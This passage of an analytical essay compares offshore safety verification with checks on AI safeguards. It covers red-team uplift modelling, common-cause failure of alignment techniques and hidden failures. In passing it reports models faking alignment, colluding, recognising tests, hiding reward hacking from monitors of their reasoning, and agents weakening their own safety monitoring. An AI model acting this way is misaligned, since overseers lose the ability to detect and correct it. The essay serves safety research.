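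The pilot cannot show how common the problem was, because the number of inspections is not given and the team deliberately looked for weak spots. The same gap could easily arise with an AI safeguard. A verifier might confirm that a classifier blocks harmful answers to single questions, without noticing that the developer's own threat assessment is mostly about people who spread a request over many conversations.

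### Finding the same faults again

Nawaz, Matellini and colleagues (2025), in *Lloyd's Register Next-Generation Verifiers*, argue that the system is still reactive because too few people ask why faults come back after verifiers report them and duty holders fix them. Most of the team worked for Lloyd's Register, which is itself a verifier. Although the paper is dated 2025, they wrote it in about 2020, using inspection data from 2015 to 2019.

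The sample covered findings by ten verifiers on 20 installations run by eight duty holders. Over the five years, the verifiers made 163 recommendations about ventilation systems, 132 about deluge systems and 42 about the doors of temporary refuges. HSE had singled out the same equipment in Key Programme 3, although the doors now seemed to have improved. Of the 132 deluge recommendations, 28 were about fire pumps. The other 104 fell into nine recurring types, including blocked nozzles, and about a third of them concerned postponed maintenance or inadequate records. The public inquiry into Piper Alpha had found about half the nozzles blocked in one part of the platform. Only one of the deluge recommendations had the highest severity.

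The 104 recommendations come to roughly one per installation per year. Nawaz and colleagues see this as a sign that verification is not working well, but it could equally mean that the verifiers were doing their job and the duty holders were not. They note that the verifiers were consistent in spotting deluge faults, but think verifiers should do more with their data, for example by combining several minor findings about the same equipment into one serious finding.

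They also surveyed 30 verifiers. All but one said that duty holders had no influence over which areas they inspected or what they reported. This is reassuring, though people seldom admit to a lack of independence. Twenty-two disagreed that verification firms use a comprehensive method to review performance standards, and said in effect that they rely heavily on experience. The survey also found that duty holders seldom involve verifiers in drawing bow-tie diagrams, which may help explain the missing line of sight.

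More encouragingly, Offshore Engineer (2016) cites HSE data showing that the average number of open "level 2" findings per installation fell from about 14 in 2008 to about seven in late 2014. Nawaz and colleagues define a level 2 finding as the failure of a single performance standard. The fall could reflect better equipment, quicker repairs or less demanding verifiers.

### Outside checks on AI companies

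The AI Security Institute recommends that third parties examine the evidence for a developer's safeguards. For the hypothetical biology classifier, an outside checker modelled on the offshore verifier would comment on the developer's list of safeguards before release. It would then confirm that the developer had fixed the 299 test requests and the pass mark in advance, run some tests of its own, and check the logs for periods when the classifier was down.

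METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published one such check in October 2026: *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims that its developer did not intend, was low. METR's best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. Similarly, an offshore platform with hardly any gas on board may be safe with a broken fire pump, but its owner should fix the pump before the gas arrives. METR called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

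Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models itself, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 92, the Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation and request access to the model, including its source code. The regulator therefore chooses the checker and receives the findings, which removes the commercial pressure a verifier may feel. But the Act does not require a developer to wait for the Commission to accept a safety case before releasing a model.

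It is also unclear how far the Commission's powers apply before a model is released. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, except testing in real-world conditions. The Commission may therefore be unable to use the Act to police some of the riskiest work on a new model. An offshore verifier, by contrast, starts work before the platform's design is complete.

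## Where AI safeguards behave differently from offshore equipment

### Attackers look for the gaps

A fire starts near a blocked nozzle only by chance, but people who want to misuse an AI model search for weak spots in its safeguards. When one of them gets past a safeguard, others can copy the method. A failure rate measured on a fixed set of tests is therefore a poor guide to the failure rate after release. The hypothetical biology classifier, for example, could pass its 299-request test fairly and still stop far fewer than 99% of the harmful answers that attackers try to get.

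One reply is to measure how much effort it takes to defeat the safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through this for an imaginary developer whose model could help a novice cause large-scale harm. Novice here means someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The developer wants to show that the protected model adds no more than a threshold T to the expected harm, measured for example in deaths or financial damage per year.

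Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the route to harm. A red team then tries to get the model to fulfil them, and the developer records how many requests each member has succeeded with after a given time. Each answer gets a score from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model). The developer tests account bans separately, since red-teamers who keep losing their accounts would learn little about the other safeguards. In the main test, red-teamers keep their accounts, but each ban they would have received adds to their recorded time.

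The developer puts the results into what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. For any situation, with or without the AI model, the annual risk is:

risk = *n* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *n* is the expected number of attempts per year and *D* is the expected damage from a successful one. The function *f*(*t*) describes how much time people are willing to spend on an attempt, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after spending time *t*. The developer calculates the risk with the protected model available and again with no model. The difference is the model's contribution, which the developer compares with T.

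Safeguards lower the risk by making attempts take longer. Suppose that someone needs time *r*/*Q* to make *r* requests to an unprotected model, and extra time *E*(*r*) to get those requests past the safeguards. Then:

*p*<sub>protected</sub>(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*<sub>unprotected</sub>(*r*/*Q*)

Attackers reach the same chance of success later, and some will have given up by then. In an invented example, safeguards double the time needed, and half the attackers give up after 60 days and the other half after 120.

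| Situation | Success within 60 days | Success within 120 days | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 0.5% | 1.5% | 1% |
| Model without safeguards | 5% | 20% | 12.5% |
| Model with safeguards | 1% | 5% | 3% |

If there is one attempt a year, the unprotected model adds 11.5 percentage points to the annual chance of a successful attack, or about one extra successful attack every nine years. The protected model adds two points, or one extra successful attack every 50 years. A developer that tolerates only one per century would still have to improve the safeguards before release.

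After release, the red team keeps looking for weaknesses, perhaps through a programme that pays outsiders to report them. If the estimated risk is heading above T, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues simulated a worst case in which the safeguards suddenly stop working. With their example figures, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices need a long time to complete an attempt. But those three months begin when the method of bypassing the safeguards starts to spread, so a developer that hears about it ten weeks later has only about three weeks left to respond.

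The uplift model rests on six assumptions:

- Novices succeed only if they spend at least two weeks on an attempt.
- The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over the year.
- Each attempt is independent of the others.
- The AI model affects the risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
- Novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unprotected model.
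- They aim for a fixed number of requests per day and gain little from making more.

Clymer and colleagues admit that some of these are false, but think a developer can compensate by choosing pessimistic figures, though too much pessimism would burden developers with false alarms. They call the uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. It also suits slow kinds of harm best. A month is much too long when a few requests can do serious damage, and they leave that problem to future work. Their example also excludes skilled and well-funded attackers.

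*Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a summary from the AI Security Institute, presents the method as one option among several. A developer could instead argue that its model is too weak to be dangerous even without safeguards. Still, the safety case links a test result to an amount of harm, which the control thresholds in the SaferAI framework did not do. That link is only as reliable as the experts' guesses about how many people will try to misuse the model and how long they will persist.

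### Barriers that fail together

Developers usually rely on several safeguards at once, hoping that one will catch what another misses. Engineers call this defence in depth. If two barriers each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail only once in 10,000 times. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, a paper on protecting the Large Hadron Collider and the people who work there, gives a formula for what happens when they are not fully independent:

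P(both fail) = *c* + (1 − *c*)*ab*

Here *c* is the chance that a single cause defeats both barriers, while *a* and *b* are their remaining failure rates when no such cause is present. With *a* = *b* = 0.01 and *c* = 0, the result is 0.0001. Raising *c* to 0.001 makes it about 0.0011, eleven times as high. Sakharov offers the formula as an illustration and warns against using it as a general one, but it shows that effort should go into reducing *c*. Making both barriers ten times as reliable would only reduce the result from 0.0011 to 0.0010, and adding a third barrier that the same cause could defeat would help about as little. Cutting *c* to 0.0001 would reduce it to 0.0002.

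Offshore safeguards can also fail together from a common cause. On Piper Alpha, the first explosions disabled several systems at once. Sakharov lists shared sensors, power supplies, software and maintenance procedures as typical common causes, and notes that using different technologies doesn't remove all of them. In a particle collider, for example, several different instruments can detect a fault, but they may all depend on the same equipment to dump the beam.

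An engineer can trace a cable to see whether two pumps share a generator, but finding out whether two AI safeguards share a weakness is much harder. For instance, a model's refusal training and the classifier that screens its answers might have the same blind spots because both used similar training examples.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, tried to identify such overlaps by comparing seven alignment techniques with seven conditions under which a technique might fail. Alignment techniques are meant to make a model behave well in the first place. They did not cover monitoring or other outer layers.

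The techniques that they judge most likely to fail together are cheap and fit easily into the way companies already train models:

- **Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)** rewards a model for answers that people rate highly.
- **Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF)** has another AI model do the rating, following written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong generalisation** uses a less capable supervisor to train a more capable model.

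RLHF could fail once a model is so capable that people can no longer judge its answers. RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation could fail if capabilities jump so suddenly that the supervising model is too weak to guide the new one. All three could fail if a model learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developer's aims, if judging an answer is about as hard as producing it, or if good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations. None of them reliably prevents emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. The AI systems involved in RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation might also collude, a risk that RLHF avoids.

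Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering. In debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Representation engineering finds patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and adjusts them. Debate might expose a model that is only pretending to be aligned, which representation engineering could miss. Representation engineering should work better than debate against collusion and emergent misalignment. Their main shared weakness is that a model may generalise from its training in dangerous ways. Six of the seven techniques have this weakness. The exception is Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. Dung and Mai expect it to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so companies would have little reason to use it.

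These judgements come from reasoning, and Dung and Mai call them exploratory. The paper also contradicts itself in places. For example, its summary table lists a technique called iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, while the text says it may be prone to both. Techniques that share a condition for failure also won't necessarily fail on the same occasion, so readers can't get a value of *c* from the table. Dung and Mai do make a good case that a developer should sometimes prefer a less reliable technique with different weaknesses over a more reliable one with the same weaknesses. It is still an open question whether debate works in practice and whether it combines well with present training methods.

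### Failures that training can hide

The formula treats failure rates as known, but some failures don't show up until somebody needs the equipment. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguishes evident failures from hidden ones. A flat tyre is an evident failure because the driver soon notices it, while a flat spare is a hidden one, as is a rarely used refinery valve that has stuck open. Hidden failures are especially dangerous because they often affect equipment that people need only in an emergency.

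The usual remedy is regular testing, and its effect is easy to estimate. Suppose a fire pump develops a hidden fault once every ten years on average, at a random moment, and the crew repairs it as soon as a test reveals it. On average, the fault will have existed for half the interval between tests, so the pump is broken about 5% of the time with yearly tests and about 0.1% with weekly tests. This calculation assumes that a broken pump always fails its test, which is reasonable for most pump faults.

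That assumption is less safe for an AI model, because developers can use test results in training. The engineer's example is a test that simulates a situation where the model has a reason to deceive its trainers. If the model deceives them, the developers have learned something useful. If they then train the model to pass the test, it may become more honest, or it may only get better at not getting caught, which would hide the failure the test had revealed.

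Google saw something like this while developing Gemini 4 Argon. Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that a penalty for reward hacking, which means getting a good score without properly doing the task, was accidentally applied to the reasoning that a model wrote out before answering. The measurements, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), come from a small training run that was not part of any production model.

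During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features that suggest a shortcut became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who monitored only the wording would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

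This was only one small run, and most shortcuts were still visible in the reasoning when it ended. But the remedy seems clear enough, and Google's policy is not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Clymer and colleagues apply a similar rule to misuse safeguards. Their hypothetical developer does not train on the red team's attacks, except through routine fixes that it would also make after release, because the safeguards might otherwise learn to stop only that red team. Repairing an offshore pump after a failed test carries no such risk, since the repair can't make the pump pass the next test while leaving it broken.

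Even if developers keep tests out of training, some models can recognise a test, as *nostalgebraist's shortform* pointed out about Claude 4, a 2025 model. Good results may therefore not reflect how these models behave in ordinary use. OpenAI has also reported cases in which AI agents weakened their own safety monitoring while carrying out routine instructions. The misuse safety case depends on the model behaving in tests as it does after release. Clymer and colleagues defended that assumption in 2025, partly by arguing that models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. A developer making the same case today would need new evidence for the assumption.

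### Specifying what a very capable system should do

All of this assumes that somebody can write down what the system is supposed to do. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Steven Byrnes argues that nobody can yet do this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Byrnes is an AI safety researcher who used to work as a physicist at an engineering firm, alongside people who built parts for spacecraft and missile guidance. They knew exactly what a part had to do and what conditions it had to survive. They understood the part well enough to predict its performance, and they checked their predictions against detailed test measurements.

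Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called for hundreds of pages of specifications with acceptable error tolerances for different applications. Byrnes replied with the example of an AGI asked to build an innovative company, as Jeff Bezos did. In 1994 nobody could have written a specification for running a modern cloud computing business, because nobody had invented that kind of business yet. An AGI entrepreneur would be valuable because it could handle tasks that its owners had not foreseen.

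Byrnes thinks that specifying only what the AI must not do, such as break the law, fails too. A clever AI that obeys only the letter of the rules will find loopholes in a list of any length. One rule against doing bad things would be enough if the AI reliably obeyed the spirit of its rules, but nobody knows how to build a system that reliably obeys even that one.

Byrnes still regards careful engineering as the bare minimum for AGI. The first AGIs that can act freely in the world will have to behave well without a rehearsal, just as a sensor on the Parker Solar Probe had to work on its first trip through the sun's outer atmosphere. A specification for such an AGI would presumably have to cover its motives rather than its individual actions, but Byrnes admits to not knowing how to write one.

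A commenter on the essay replied that engineers could aim for very high reliability on narrow tasks, such as a 99.99% success rate against certain kinds of hack in a single run of a language model, without solving the whole problem at once. The commenter compared this to car makers, who build safer vehicles without having to predict everything that cars will do to society.

Byrnes answered that this was like engineering a car for a warm, dry indoor track at under 10 km/h. The car might be 99.99% reliable there but useless at high speed in cold rain. This is a distribution shift, a systematic difference between test conditions and conditions of use, and it can cause failures whether there is one car or a million. To trust a system across such a shift, engineers need to understand how it works well enough to predict its behavior in the new conditions. Byrnes argued that language models can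 be reliable at a specific task in a specific setting but sometimes go badly wrong in unusual settings.

The commenter and Byrnes are partly talking about different things. Offshore performance standards cover the equipment that limits the damage when something goes wrong, not how to run a profitable oil company. A classifier has a similarly limited job that a developer can describe. But Byrnes's point about testing applies to classifiers too, because attackers will deliberately create conditions that the developer didn't test. A narrow safeguard also offers little protection against an AGI that pursues the wrong goals in ways nobody thought to block.

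Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), of the University of York, argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI developers have abandoned established safety engineering too soon. They object that most safety cases for advanced AI begin when the model is finished. The developer tests it, finds no serious problem and argues that it is safe to release. Aircraft engineers also test their engines, but those tests are one step among many, and an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions made throughout its design.

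Feakins and colleagues therefore want a safety case to start with development and continue until the system is retired. A developer would record each hazard, the measures taken against it and the remaining risk, and a named owner would decide whether to accept that risk. Their main examples of hazards are deceptive models and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For weapons, they suggest first removing dangerous knowledge from the training data. Since a developer cannot remove all of it, it would then add RLHF, followed by another kind of training, deliberative alignment, to reduce the remaining risk. RLHF and deliberative alignment both change the behaviour of the same model, so by Dung and Mai's reasoning the developer should also ask whether they would fail together.

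This partly answers Byrnes's objection. A developer that has to consider hazards before training might choose a design that is easier to understand, or decide not to build the system at all, without first having to specify everything the system should do. But Feakins and colleagues concede that many quantitative methods from safety engineering may struggle with systems as unpredictable as advanced AI. They also say that setting safety requirements is one of the biggest difficulties. In older industries, engineers can derive these requirements from laws and agreed standards, and Feakins and colleagues cite the 1992 offshore safety case regulations as an example. AI developers have far fewer settled standards to start from.
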